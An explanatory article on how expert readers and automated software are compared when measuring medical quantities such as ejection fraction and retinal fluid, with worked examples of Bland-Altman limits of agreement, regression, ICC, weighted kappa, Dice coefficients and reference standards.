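# Expert judgement and automated measurement in medicine: how each is tested against the other

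## What is compared when an expert and an algorithm measure the same thing?

Many quantities that guide diagnosis and treatment are measured from medical images and recordings, such as the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, the amount of scar tissue in a liver, the volume of a brain lesion, and the density of a breast. For most of the history of imaging, a trained person estimated them by eye or with a tracing tool. Software can now estimate many of them from the same images. Many studies compare the two, partly because hospitals want to know whether software can replace or check the expert, and partly because experts often disagree when they measure the same image.

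Here, a *reader* is a human expert who measures or grades an image, slide or recording. The *automated value* is the number, grade or outline that software produces without human adjustment. The *reference standard* is the value a study treats as correct, which in much of medicine is another reader's value.

### One patient's ejection fraction

The left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pumps out only part of its blood with each beat. The percentage it pumps out is called the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF). Cardiologists use LVEF to classify heart failure and choose treatment, and they usually measure it from an echocardiogram, an ultrasound video of the beating heart.

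A reader can watch the video loop and judge by eye: the walls move inward less than they should, so perhaps 40%. The slower way is to trace the inner edge of the chamber on two still frames, one at its fullest (end-diastole) and one at its smallest (end-systole), and to compute a volume from each tracing. Then

LVEF = (full volume − emptied volume) ÷ full volume × 100%

If the left ventricle holds 120 ml when full and 72 ml after it contracts, it has pumped out 48 ml, and the LVEF is 48 ÷ 120, or 40%.

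An ultrasound frame is a flat slice, so the volumes rest on geometry. The usual technique, the biplane Simpson method, combines two views taken from the tip of the heart, one showing two of its chambers and the other all four. It treats the ventricle as a stack of oval disks. One view supplies each disk's width *a*, the other its depth *b*, and for a ventricle of length *L* cut into *n* disks

volume = (π/4) × (*L*/*n*) × (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *aₙbₙ*)

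If a ventricle 8 cm long is divided into 20 disks, each disk is 0.4 cm thick. A disk near the middle that measures 5.0 by 4.8 cm holds about 7.5 ml.

The tracing also follows conventions, which *How can common errors in left heart echocardiography be avoided?* (Hagendorff, Stöbe and colleagues, 2025) sets out for a German expert group. The papillary muscles, which anchor the mitral valve, count as part of the cavity, and so do the gaps in the spongy inner layer of the wall. The length of the ventricle should differ by no more than 10% between the two views. Readers should average three consecutive beats in a regular rhythm and at least five in atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. The method assumes that the ventricle is shaped like an elongated ellipsoid, which is not true of some diseased hearts.

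Small tracing errors can change the LVEF. If the heart chamber holds 120 ml when full and 72 ml after emptying, the LVEF is 40%. A reader who traces the emptied chamber slightly too small, at 66 ml, gets 45%, and one who traces it slightly too large, at 78 ml, gets 35%. But if a reader underestimates both volumes by a tenth, at 108 ml and 64.8 ml, the LVEF is still exactly 40% even though both volumes are wrong.

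Software starts from the same video. Some programs follow the reader's procedure by outlining the chamber, finding the largest and smallest outlines and applying the volume formula. Others use a neural network to estimate LVEF without outlines. Developers adjust the network on a large set of videos with known LVEFs to minimize the average squared difference between its output and those values. *Anatomically Constrained Transformers for Echocardiogram Analysis* (2025) notes that the known values may come from 2D ultrasound, 3D ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A network fitted to readers' tracings estimates the LVEF those readers would have recorded, while one fitted to MRI values uses an ultrasound video to estimate what an MRI scan would have given.

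### The measurand

That difference concerns the *measurand*, which the JCGM (2012), the joint committee behind the *International vocabulary of metrology*, defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". A commentary, *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, concludes that analysts therefore have to work out what they are going to measure and state it at the beginning of any publication of the result.

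Left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF) can be measured from one heartbeat or averaged over five, and from one view or two. Each choice defines a slightly different quantity under the same name. *Methodological discordance between apical four-chamber and biplane Simpson's method* (2026) compares LVEF from the four-chamber view alone with LVEF from both views, using the same annotated image sequences so that separate tracings add little noise. Some programs use only the four-chamber view, so part of their disagreement with a two-view reader may come from the difference in views rather than in skill.

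Lin, Qin and Chen (2026), in *An intact blood-wall interface as a transport readout of ejection fraction*, reject the two-frame calculation, arguing that the ventricle fills and ejects continuously and that two snapshots discard most of the motion. This is better read as a proposal for a different measurand than as a correction of the old one, because LVEF as cardiologists define it needs only the two volumes.

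Any definition of what is being measured has finite detail, so even a perfect instrument leaves a range of values that fit the definition equally well, and the true value cannot be known in practice. The JCGM calls this remaining vagueness definitional uncertainty.

### Bias, repeatability and reproducibility

*Bias* is the average difference between a measurement and the one it is compared with. If software gives 43, 52 and 61 for three patients and a reader gives 40, 50 and 57, the differences are 3, 2 and 4, and the software's bias against the reader is +3 points. This doesn't mean the software is wrong, because the reader may be 3 points low. Bias can also change with the size of the quantity being measured. *Evaluation of an ultrasound bladder scanner in supine and standing position* compares a scanner with computed tomography (CT) and separates fixed bias, which is the same for every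 bladder, from proportional bias, which grows as the bladder fills.

Bias can be small even when errors in individual patients are large. The review *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2026) describes a set of more than 14,000 echocardiograms in which automated LVEF averaged 1.8 points below the manual value. But the limits of agreement, the range expected to hold about 95% of the individual differences, extended 14.9 points on either side of that average.

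*Repeatability* is how closely measurements agree when someone repeats them under the same conditions. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when the reader, scanner, site or other conditions change. Ye, Lim and Huang (2022), in *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers*, put both into one model:

measured value = true value + repeat error + condition error + interaction

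The repeat error varies from one attempt to the next. The condition error is specific to a scanner or site. The interaction arises when a site distorts some patients' measurements more than others'. Suppose a patient's true left ventricular ejection fraction is 40% and the routine at one hospital adds 2 points. Repeated examinations there will scatter around 42%, perhaps very tightly, but repetition alone can't reveal the extra 2 points. To find them, investigators need an outside value, which they can get by scanning a phantom, a test object whose dimensions they already know.

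A program with fixed settings normally returns the same number every time it processes the same file. Its perfect repeatability on a stored video is therefore almost meaningless, and comparing it with a reader's repeat tracings of that video makes the program look better than it is. An informative test of repeatability needs a new recording of the same patient.

### Patient, image, reading

When two LVEF values for one person differ, the patient may have changed, the image may be imperfect, or the reader or program may have misread it.

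Change in the patient is the easiest of these to overlook, because no one has made a mistake. Hagendorff and colleagues note that LVEF falls as the heart rate rises and, in an irregular rhythm, can differ from one beat to the next. Image faults include rib shadows, lung that hides part of the wall, and above all foreshortening, in which the ultrasound plane misses the tip of the ventricle and the chamber looks shorter than it is. Misreading means choosing the wrong frame or drawing the line on the wrong side of the spongy layer.

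How a study collects its repeat measurements determines which sources of variation it can detect. Two readings of one stored video can differ only because of the reading. A second recording made a few minutes later adds differences in the image and small changes in the patient. A recording made months later adds differences from every source. Pettersen, Sabo and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time deep learning-based image guiding and automated left ventricular measurements*, held the reading constant by using software to make the measurements. Two sonographers and a cardiologist each examined 47 patients, and one sonographer had a live guide for avoiding foreshortening. Differences between examiners therefore had to come from the recordings or the patient, and the study could test how the guide affected them.

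Most comparisons of readers with algorithms give both the same stored video. This tests reading alone, but any fault in the image affects both. If the picture cuts off the tip of the ventricle, for example, reader and program can agree closely on a volume that is too small.

### Numbers, grades and outlines

LVEF is a continuous number, so subtracting one value from another makes sense. Many expert judgements are instead ordered grades, such as the stages of liver scarring. The JCGM calls these ordinal quantities, and differences and ratios between them have no physical meaning. Stage 4 is worse than stage 2, but that does not mean there is twice as much scarring. *DCE-MRI, DW-MRI, and MRS in Cancer* makes the same point about BI-RADS, the scale on which radiologists record how suspicious a breast finding is. An average error of "half a grade" therefore assumes that the steps between grades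 are equal, which nobody has established. Studies of grades generally use other statistics, such as weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises larger disagreements more.

Turning numbers into grades also changes the result of a comparison. If a clinic sets a cutoff at 40%, measurements of 39% and 41% count as disagreement, while 41% and 55% count as agreement.

An outline contains more information than the area or volume calculated from it. Two tracings may each enclose 20 cm² but share only 16 cm², so their areas match even though a fifth of each lies outside the other. For this reason, *Deep Learning-Based Automated Detection, Segmentation, and Quantification of Retinal Fluid* (2026) scores the overlap of outlines separately from the agreement of the volumes calculated from them. Where the errors fall matters to a surgeon or radiotherapist, but may not matter to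 a clinic that wants only the volume, provided the errors cancel out.

### Ways to set up the comparison

The most common design treats the expert reader's measurement as the reference and counts any difference from it as the algorithm's error. This shows how well the software reproduces expert practice, which may be all a hospital wants, but it cannot show that the software is better than the expert. If the true LVEF is 40%, the reader records 46% and the program gives 41%, the program is given an error of 5 points, although it is only 1 point from the true value. It also matters whether the reader works independently of the software. In the retinal fluid study just mentioned, two graders reviewed and corrected the software's own outlines, and the corrected versions became the reference. Graders who start from a finished outline will probably leave borderline edges where they are, which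 raises the agreement.

The algorithm can also be used to check the reader. A large difference between their measurements prompts a second look, ideally by someone who does not know which value came from which. This works well for catching slips such as a wrong frame or a mistyped volume, but poorly for catching mistakes that the reader and the algorithm share. A program fitted to the work of readers who all trace too tightly will also trace too tightly, so comparing its measurements with theirs will not reveal the error.

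To find out whether the expert or the algorithm is closer to the truth, investigators need a third method that depends on neither, such as MRI for the heart or CT for the bladder. This design can reveal bias in both directions. But the third method has its own errors and sometimes measures a different quantity, and the patient may change between scans done on different days. The bladder study uses the term "agreement" with CT instead of "accuracy" because CT only approximates the true volume. How the developers built the software also matters, because a program fitted to MRI values has an advantage over readers when MRI is the reference.

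The designs described so far test the algorithm alone. In assisted reading, a reader sees the automated value and can accept or change it, so the study measures their combined performance. An algorithm that performs well alone may not produce good assisted results, because the reader may overrule correct values or accept wrong ones. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that manually correcting automatic heart outlines significantly increases the variability of the measurement. Assisted studies come closest to how clinics use such tools, but they do not measure how the software would perform unsupervised.

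### When the two measure different things: fluid in the retina

All of these designs assume that the reader and the software measure the same quantity, but in neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, they often measure different ones. In this disease, abnormal blood vessels leak fluid into and beneath the retina, and doctors inject drugs that suppress the leakage. They decide when to inject again using optical coherence tomography (OCT), which builds a three-dimensional scan of the retina from thin cross-sections. Measuring fluid by hand through the whole scan takes too long for a clinic, so readers judge whether fluid is present or rely on the thickness of the retina at its centre. Software can add up the fluid in every cross-section to give a volume.

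Height and volume can rank two eyes in opposite order. If the fluid is treated as a flat cylinder, a pocket 200 micrometres high and 1 mm across holds about 157 nanolitres, while one 100 micrometres high and 2 mm across holds about 314. An expert who goes by height will rate the first eye as worse and a program that uses volume will rate the second as worse, even though both have measured correctly.

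*Performance of retinal fluid monitoring in OCT imaging by automated deep learning* (Pawloff, Gerendas and colleagues, 2023) examined how far the two quantities diverge in about 41,000 scans from two drug trials, HAWK and HARRIER. It measured height as the average thickness of the retina in the central millimetre. Software measured this thickness throughout, and the study checked it against an expert reading centre on a sample of about 100 visits. The rank correlation between software and experts was 0.94 when both used the same lower boundary (1 would mean identical ordering), but it fell to 0.82 in the same eyes when the experts' definition extended to a deeper layer.

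Thickness did much worse when compared with fluid volume. Before treatment, its rank correlation with the volume of fluid inside the retina, measured in the same central millimetre, was about 0.5 in both trials. Its correlation with fluid beneath the retina was about 0.09. During treatment, the correlations for the central millimetre were between 0.24 and 0.31, and the highest for wider areas of the retina was 0.36. The paper's abstract gives somewhat higher figures, but none is above 0.62, which is still too low for thickness to stand in for fluid volume. The correlations are weak partly because scarring and tissue loss alter thickness without any fluid, and because much of the fluid beneath the retina lies outside the central millimetre.

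The same study also compared the software's volumes with experts' judgements of whether fluid was present. Given one scan that the experts had marked as containing fluid within the retina and one that they had not, the software assigned the larger volume to the first about 93% of the time in HARRIER and 85% in HAWK. This is decent evidence that the software finds fluid where experts do, but little evidence that a reading of 300 nanolitres is accurate, because no expert had measured a volume.

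Michl, Gerendas and colleagues (2025) faced a similar mismatch in *Comparison of AI‐based retinal fluid monitoring in neovascular age‐related macular degeneration*. They asked retina specialists, other ophthalmologists and orthoptists whether fluid had increased, decreased or stayed stable. To compare such an answer with a volume, someone has to decide how many nanolitres count as an increase, and the agreement will depend partly on that choice.

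The choice of quantity affects how patients are treated. Several recent drug trials set the interval between injections by central thickness, and Pawloff and colleagues found that the rise that triggers retreatment ranges from 25 to 75 micrometres. An eye can collect fluid away from the centre without its central thickness rising enough to meet any of those thresholds.

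## How is agreement between an expert and an algorithm calculated?

When a reader and an algorithm measure the same quantity in the same patients, each patient has two values. A clinician wants to know how far apart the two are likely to be in the next patient. The worked example below uses invented LVEFs, ranging from severely reduced to normal, for six patients. The difference is the algorithm's value minus the reader's.

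| Patient | Reader (%) | Algorithm (%) | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 58 | −2 | 59 |
| 2 | 55 | 56 | +1 | 55.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 45 | −5 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 42 | +2 | 41 |
| 5 | 35 | 30 | −5 | 32.5 |
| 6 | 30 | 33 | +3 | 31.5 |

### Why correlation misleads

Many studies report the correlation coefficient, *r*. To calculate it, multiply each patient's distance from the reader's mean by the same patient's distance from the algorithm's mean, add up the products, and scale the total so that it cannot exceed 1. With *x* for the reader and *y* for the algorithm,

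*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) ÷ √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²] = 650 ÷ √(700 × 662) ≈ 0.95

An *r* of 0.95 does not show that the reader and the algorithm agree. If the algorithm added 10 percentage points to every value, the patient whom the reader puts at 30% would get 43%, but *r* would still be 0.95, because the algorithm's mean would also rise by 10 and each value would stay the same distance from it. A high correlation means that the plotted points lie close to some rising straight line, while agreement requires them to lie close to the line where the two values are equal.

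Bland and Altman (1986) made this case to doctors in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, now one of the most cited papers in medicine. They also pointed out that *r* depends on who is in the sample. For the six patients above, *r* is 0.95, but it is 0.93 among the three with the highest LVEFs and 0.72 among the three with the lowest, although the algorithm can hardly agree worse with the reader in each half of the group than in the whole. A study that mixes healthy volunteers with patients in severe heart failure will almost certainly get a high *r*. The *p*-value usually reported with *r* doesn't help, since it tests only whether the two sets of numbers are related at all, and measurements from two methods designed to measure the same thing nearly always are.

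Correlation can miss a large bias. Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, describe a comparison of ultrasound and MRI in 40 kidneys where the two methods' volume measurements differed by about 25% on average.

### Bias and limits of agreement

Bland and Altman proposed working with the differences instead. Their mean, −1, is the bias. Their standard deviation is

*s* = √[Σ(*d* − *d̄*)² ÷ (*n* − 1)] = √(62 ÷ 5) ≈ 3.5

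If the differences follow a Normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their mean. The limits of agreement are therefore

−1 ± 1.96 × 3.52, or −7.9 and +5.9

For a new patient, the algorithm's result will probably fall between 8 points below the reader's and 6 points above it. If the algorithm adds 10 to every result, the bias becomes +9 and the limits become +2.1 and +15.9, which makes the fault obvious. Bland and Altman's example compared two meters for peak flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out, in 17 people. The correlation was 0.94, but the limits ran from about −80 to +76 litres per minute, which they judged unacceptable for clinical use. How narrow the limits have to be depends on what doctors will do with the measurement.

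A Bland-Altman plot shows each patient's difference on the vertical axis and the average of the two measurements on the horizontal axis, with lines at the bias and the limits of agreement. The plot is used to check the assumptions that the bias and the scatter of the differences are the same for small and large measurements. A histogram of the differences is used to check the third assumption, that they are roughly Normal, though the measurements themselves need not be. In 2003 Bland and Altman complained that many researchers mistook the plot for the analysis itself and that hardly anyone drew the histogram.

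Limits of agreement reflect the errors of both methods. If a reader's own errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, an error-free algorithm would still have limits of about ±5.9 against that reader. Averaging repeated readings reduces the reader's error, so a study that compares an algorithm with the mean of several readings will get narrower limits than would apply in a clinic that takes one reading per patient. In the peak flow data, the standard deviation of the differences was 33.2 when each value was the mean of two attempts, and 37.7 after Bland and Altman corrected for the averaging.

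Studies with repeated measurements can also go wrong by counting five heartbeats from one patient as if they came from five patients, because beats from one heart resemble each other. In *A scoping review of statistical methods*, Brousseau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 publications on repeated measurements and generally recommend versions of the limits of agreement that allow for the repeats. In ten of the 29, different statistics led to different conclusions about the same measurements. In nine of those ten, the limits of agreement indicated disagreement where another method had indicated agreement. The choice of statistic can therefore decide the conclusion, though this does not prove the limits right, since each conclusion also depends on the cutoff the researchers chose.

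### How uncertain the limits are

Six patients give only a rough estimate of the limits. Bland and Altman's approximate standard error for each limit is √(3*s*² ÷ *n*), which here is 2.5 points. With so few patients, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way, so the lower limit could be between −14.3 and −1.5 and the upper limit between −0.5 and +12.3. This sample is too small to show whether the program stays within a few points of the reader or is sometimes 12 points out.

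The same formula, turned round, gives the number of patients a study needs. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (2024), a review of sample sizes, sets out Bland's version:

*n* = 3 × (2 × 1.96 × *s* ÷ *w*)²

where *w* is the full width of the confidence interval. To know each LVEF limit to within 1 point either way, with *s* at 3.52, a study needs about 143 patients. *Validation of the Posture Analyzing and Virtual Reconstruction (PAViR) System* (2026) planned its test of software that measures leg alignment from photographs in this way. It aimed to know each limit to within 0.2 degrees and arrived at a minimum of 54 people. Few guidelines ask for such planning. *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis* (2020) found only one proposed checklist that required authors to justify their sample size.

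The approximate intervals are symmetric around each limit, which is not quite right. Shieh (2018), in *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman's approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement*, recommends exact intervals, which lie further out. When an observer and a machine both measured the blood pressure of 85 people, the upper limit was 22 mmHg, with an approximate interval of 14.9 to 29.4 and an exact interval of 15.8 to 30.4. A difference of about 1 mmHg hardly matters, but the approximation gets worse as samples get smaller.

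### Differences that grow with the measurement

Errors in measured volumes are often proportional to the volume. A tracing that is 10% too large adds 6 ml to a chamber of 60 ml and 24 ml to one of 240 ml. The points on the plot then fan out to the right, so a single pair of limits of agreement will be too wide for small hearts and too narrow for large ones.

The usual remedy is to take logarithms of both measurements first. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so converting the limits back gives ratios instead of millilitres. Bland and Altman's 1986 paper does this for the speed at which heart muscle shortens, measured from two ultrasound views. The limits on the logarithmic scale were −0.098 and +0.106, which convert to ratios of 0.80 and 1.27, so one view could give a value from 20% below to 27% above the other.

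When taking logarithms does not make the scatter uniform, *Measuring agreement in method comparison studies* (1999) fits one line to the differences, so that the bias can change with the size of the measurement, and a second line to the size of the scatter around the first, so that the distance between the limits can change too. The limits are then two sloping lines.

### Should the horizontal axis show the average or the reference?

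Bland and Altman (1995) showed in *Comparing methods of measurement* that plotting the differences against the expert's value is misleading, even if the study treats that value as correct. If the expert overestimates one patient's value, that patient's point moves to the right and, because the difference is algorithm minus expert, also down. An underestimate moves the point left and up. The expert's errors alone therefore make the plot slope downwards. When both methods have the same spread, the expected correlation between the difference and the expert's value is −√[(1 − *r*) ÷ 2], even if the algorithm has no bias at any level.

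Their example used 200 pairs of blood pressures, one from the finger and one from the arm. The difference (finger minus arm) had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm pressure, so the finger device appeared to read progressively lower as pressure rose. The difference had a correlation of +0.44 with the finger pressure, which suggested the opposite trend. Its correlation with the average of the two pressures was a weak +0.17.

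The objection is that an error-free reference cannot cause this tilt, so the average is the wrong choice when the reference has no error. Krouwer (2008) argued this in a letter titled *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*, where X is the reference. Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it by simulation in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two...*. Their simulated new method read 7 + 0.75 × the true value, plus a lot of noise, so on average it was about right at 25 and 5.5 units too low at 50. The plot against the average showed a constant bias of about −2 and no trend. Regression on the nearly exact reference gave an intercept of 5.4 and a slope of 0.79, with confidence intervals that included the true figures.

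This failure occurs because the trend against the average depends on the difference between the two methods' variances. In the simulation, compressing the new method's scale by a quarter cut its variance from 52 to about 29. Noise with a variance of about 23 brought it back to 52, so the effects of these two serious faults on the trend cancelled out.

In *Bland-Altman methods for comparing methods of measurement and response to criticisms* (2021), which Bland and Altman co-wrote, Mansournia, Waters and colleagues reply that Krouwer generalised from a narrow and somewhat unrealistic situation, and that the Bland-Altman method is meant for comparing two fallible measurements. This is convincing when the reference is a human reader. Taffé and colleagues suggest treating a reference as error-free only when the variance of the true values is at least 100 times the variance of its errors. The reader's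 LVEFs above have a variance of 140, so the reader's errors would need a standard deviation of about 1.2 points or less, but a 6 ml slip in tracing the emptied chamber is enough to move LVEF by 5 points. The critics are right when the reference is a phantom of known volume. They are also right that a flat plot against the average proves little if one method is much noisier than the other, which has to be checked with repeat measurements.

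A neural network fitted by least squares tends to produce values closer to the average than the readers' values, because a middling estimate gives the smallest expected squared error when a video is unclear. Cesana and Antonelli (2023), in *Bland and Altman agreement method*, reworked a simulation with the same structure, in which values predicted by ordinary regression had only about three quarters of the variance of the values they were predicting. The expected correlation between difference and average was −0.28. This effect may explain a downward slope on a plot of automated LVEF. The slope still matters to patients, because the program will on average overestimate LVEF in the weakest hearts and underestimate it in the strongest.

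### Regression that allows error in both methods

A regression line can separate a fixed bias from a proportional one. In the equation algorithm = *a* + *b* × reader, perfect agreement on average means *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Ordinary regression on the six patients gives

algorithm = 2.2 + 0.93 × reader

which suggests that the algorithm compresses the scale. But swapping the two gives reader = 1.8 + 0.98 × algorithm, which suggests that the reader compresses it. Both slopes fall below 1 because ordinary regression assumes that the variable on the horizontal axis has no error, and any error there flattens the line. If the true slope is *β*, the estimate tends towards

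*β* ÷ (1 + error variance ÷ true variance)

If the reader's error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the error variance is 9 and the true variance is about 131, so a true slope of exactly 1 would be estimated as 0.94. Bland and Altman's 2003 paper quotes researchers who took such a slope as evidence that a body scanner underestimated fat in the leanest women and overestimated it in the fattest.

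*Deming regression* allows for error in both variables. It needs the ratio *λ* of the algorithm's error variance to the reader's. Writing *S*ₓₓ and *S*ᵧᵧ for the sums of squared distances from the mean (700 and 662) and *S*ₓᵧ for the sum of products (650), the slope is

*b* = [*S*ᵧᵧ − *λS*ₓₓ + √((*S*ᵧᵧ − *λS*ₓₓ)² + 4*λS*ₓᵧ²)] ÷ 2*S*ₓᵧ

If the reader's and the algorithm's errors are equal (*λ* = 1), the slope is 0.97 and the intercept is 0.3. The slope would be 0.93 if all the error were the algorithm's and 1.02 if it were all the reader's. The direction of the apparent bias therefore depends on *λ*, which a study can estimate only from repeat measurements by both methods.

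*Passing-Bablok regression* estimates the slope as the median of the slopes between all pairs of patients. Six patients make 15 pairs, whose slopes range from −0.6 to 2.4, with a median of 0.92. (The full procedure shifts the median if any slopes are below −1, but none are here.) The intercept is the median of algorithm − 0.92 × reader, which is 4.0. Because the method uses medians, one outlier barely moves the line, and the errors need not be Normal. The method assumes a straight-line relationship and, when the slope is near 1, similar error variances for the reader and the algorithm.

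Neither line shows how far individual patients' measurements fall from it, so a study that reports only the slope and intercept omits the information about spread that limits of agreement provide.

### The intraclass correlation coefficient

The ICC is the share of all variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between patients. An analysis of variance splits the variation in the six-patient table into a patient variance of 130 and an error variance of 6.2. Then

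ICC = 130 ÷ (130 + 6.2) ≈ 0.95

This is the *consistency* form, which, like *r*, ignores any constant gap between the methods. The *absolute agreement* form adds the variance between methods to the denominator. With a bias of only −1, absolute agreement is 0.96, almost the same as consistency. If the program adds 10 points to every value, the variance between methods is about 39.5, and absolute agreement falls to 130 ÷ 175.7, or 0.74, while consistency stays at 0.95.

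The forms also differ in how they treat readers. A one-way model suits studies in which different readers measured different patients, which makes it impossible to separate a reader's bias from random error. Two-way models require every reader to measure every patient. They treat the readers either as the only ones of interest or as a sample from a larger pool, which a hospital needs if it is to generalise the result to its own staff. An ICC can also describe either a single measurement or an average of several. The ICC for the average of reader and algorithm is 0.98, but this is irrelevant to a clinic that will use only one of them.

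Every form of the ICC depends on the mix of patients. Suppose the same reader and algorithm, with the same errors, measure a group whose true LVEFs have a standard deviation of only 4 points, as might happen in a screening programme for healthy people. The patient variance is now 16, and the consistency ICC is 16 ÷ 22.2, or 0.72. The limits of agreement do not change. Recruiting more extreme patients raises the ICC without making any measurement more accurate. ICCs from different populations are therefore not comparable, and an ICC does not measure how far off a value may be in ejection fraction points.

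### Weighted kappa for ordered grades

For grades, studies count agreements instead of subtracting. Suppose a pathologist and a program grade 40 biopsies as 0, 1 or 2.

| | Program 0 | Program 1 | Program 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 0 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Pathologist 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Pathologist 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The expert and the program agree exactly on 28 of the 40 biopsies, differ by one grade on 10, and differ by two grades on 2. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If the program assigned its grades at random in the same proportions, the expected count in each cell would be the row total times the column total divided by 40. The top left cell, for example, would hold 20 × 20 ÷ 40 = 10. Adding up these expected counts gives 15 exact agreements, 15 differences of one grade and 10 of two grades.

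Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty and compares the observed total with the total expected from chance:

*κ* = 1 − (observed penalties ÷ expected penalties)

With linear weights, a difference of one grade counts as 1 and a difference of two grades counts as 2. The observed total is 10 + 4 = 14 and the expected total is 15 + 20 = 35, so kappa is 1 − 14/35 = 0.60. With quadratic weights, the same differences count as 1 and 4, the observed and expected totals are 18 and 55, and kappa is 0.67. In plain kappa, any disagreement counts as 1, the totals are 12 and 25, and kappa is 0.52.

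Quadratic weights raise kappa here because most of the disagreements are small. If 10 of the 12 disagreements spanned two grades, with the same totals in every row and column, plain kappa would still be 0.52, but linear kappa would drop to 0.37 and quadratic kappa to 0.24.

Most disagreements between real graders are by one step, so quadratic weights usually give a higher kappa than linear weights. For these 40 biopsies, the quadratic kappa of 0.67 counts as "substantial" agreement on the widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, while the linear kappa of 0.60 counts as "moderate". The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), which concerns an automated liver biopsy score, defines weighted kappa with linear weights. A weighted kappa is hard to interpret if its weights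 aren't reported, and kappas with different weights should not be compared directly.

Like the ICC, kappa depends on the mix of patients, and with quadratic weights it is nearly the same statistic as the ICC. If the 40 biopsies had only two possible grades, split evenly, 28 exact agreements would give a kappa of 0.40 instead of 0.52, because chance alone would produce 20 agreements.

### Dice and Hausdorff for outlines

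The *Dice coefficient* measures how much two outlined regions overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared area ÷ (first area + second area)

The Dice coefficient runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. The two 20 cm² tracings described earlier, which share 16 cm², have a coefficient of 32 ÷ 40, or 0.80. The *Hausdorff distance* is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other.

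The Dice coefficient and the Hausdorff distance can rank programs in opposite order. Suppose the expert outlines a round tumour with a radius of 20 mm. One program draws a concentric circle with a radius of 18 mm, which gives a Dice coefficient of 2 × 324 ÷ (400 + 324), about 0.90, and a Hausdorff distance of 2 mm. A second program reproduces the expert's circle exactly but also marks a stray speck of 1 mm², whose far corner lies 30 mm from the tumour's edge. Its Dice coefficient is above 0.999 and its Hausdorff distance is 30 mm. The second program is better for estimating the tumour's volume but could be worse for aiming radiation, unless someone deletes the speck. Many studies report the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the maximum so that a few stray points do not determine the result. The second program scores 0 mm on that measure because the speck makes up only about 3% of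 its boundary.

The Dice coefficient also depends on the size of the structure. A boundary that is 1 mm too tight all round gives 0.95 for a disk with a radius of 20 mm and 0.62 for one with a radius of 3 mm. Software that outlines small brain lesions will therefore have lower Dice coefficients than software that outlines livers, even if both place the boundary equally well.

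## What can serve as the reference standard?

Agreement statistics show how much a reader and an algorithm differ, but a study needs a reference standard to determine which of them is wrong. Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, use the term to mean the best available way to establish whether a condition is present. They recommend using "agreement" instead of terms such as "accuracy" and "sensitivity" when a study compares software with anything weaker.

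Most research on reference standards concerns whether a finding is present, not how large it is, so many of the examples below do too. The same errors affect measurements.

### From known objects to a single reader

The reference is most certain when investigators make the object being examined themselves. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews software that looks for apical periodontitis, an inflammation that destroys bone around the tip of a tooth's root. It describes a simulation, built from a high-resolution scan of a cadaver's jaw, in which researchers set the size and position of each hole in the bone. Holes confined to the spongy inner bone did not show on a simulated X-ray if they were smaller than 1 mm near an incisor or 3 mm near a molar. Because these holes are not inflamed lesions, the thresholds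 show the limits of the image but not how often dentists miss real disease.

A reference closer to clinical practice is a more exact method applied to the same patient. For teeth this is usually cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional X-ray scan. In 888 examinations that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, ordinary X-rays of single teeth showed 55% of the lesions visible on cone-beam CT. The scan also misses lesions, especially in teeth with root fillings or when the patient moves, and a person usually has to read it. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) used chest CT to judge software that reads chest X-rays. Radiologists first agreed on what the CT showed, then decided whether each abnormality was reasonably identifiable on the X-ray. The second step is fair to the software, since an X-ray cannot show everything, but it makes the reference depend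 again on a human reading of the X-ray.

Tissue can serve as the reference standard because it shows the disease itself. Investigators who cut sections from 67 teeth in cadavers found that a single digital X-ray had revealed only 27% of the lesions, while cone-beam CT had revealed 89%. In living patients, doctors take tissue only when they have a reason to. Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues point out in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (2022) that a biopsy is not appropriate for a woman whose screening mammogram looks normal. Breast screening studies can instead follow such women for years to see who develops cancer, but positive and negative results then have different reference standards. Even when a patient has a biopsy, the disease may have progressed since the scan, the needle can miss the affected part, and a pathologist still has to interpret the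 slide.

A panel of readers is a weaker reference standard than any of these because its members normally have only the information given to the algorithm. They can correct one member's mistake but can't find a lesion that the image doesn't show.

When a single reader sets the reference standard, that person's errors and habits become part of it. In a study that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, two specialists read 1,717 dental X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth, so the reference for those teeth would have depended on which specialist set it. The reader may also not be independent of the machine being tested. In *Beyond Analytical Agreement* (2026), a comparison of two blood analysers, one specialist reviewed 200 white blood cells per sample and could see the analysers' warning flags. Laboratories normally work this way, but the flags may have influenced the readings that the study then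 used to judge those flags.

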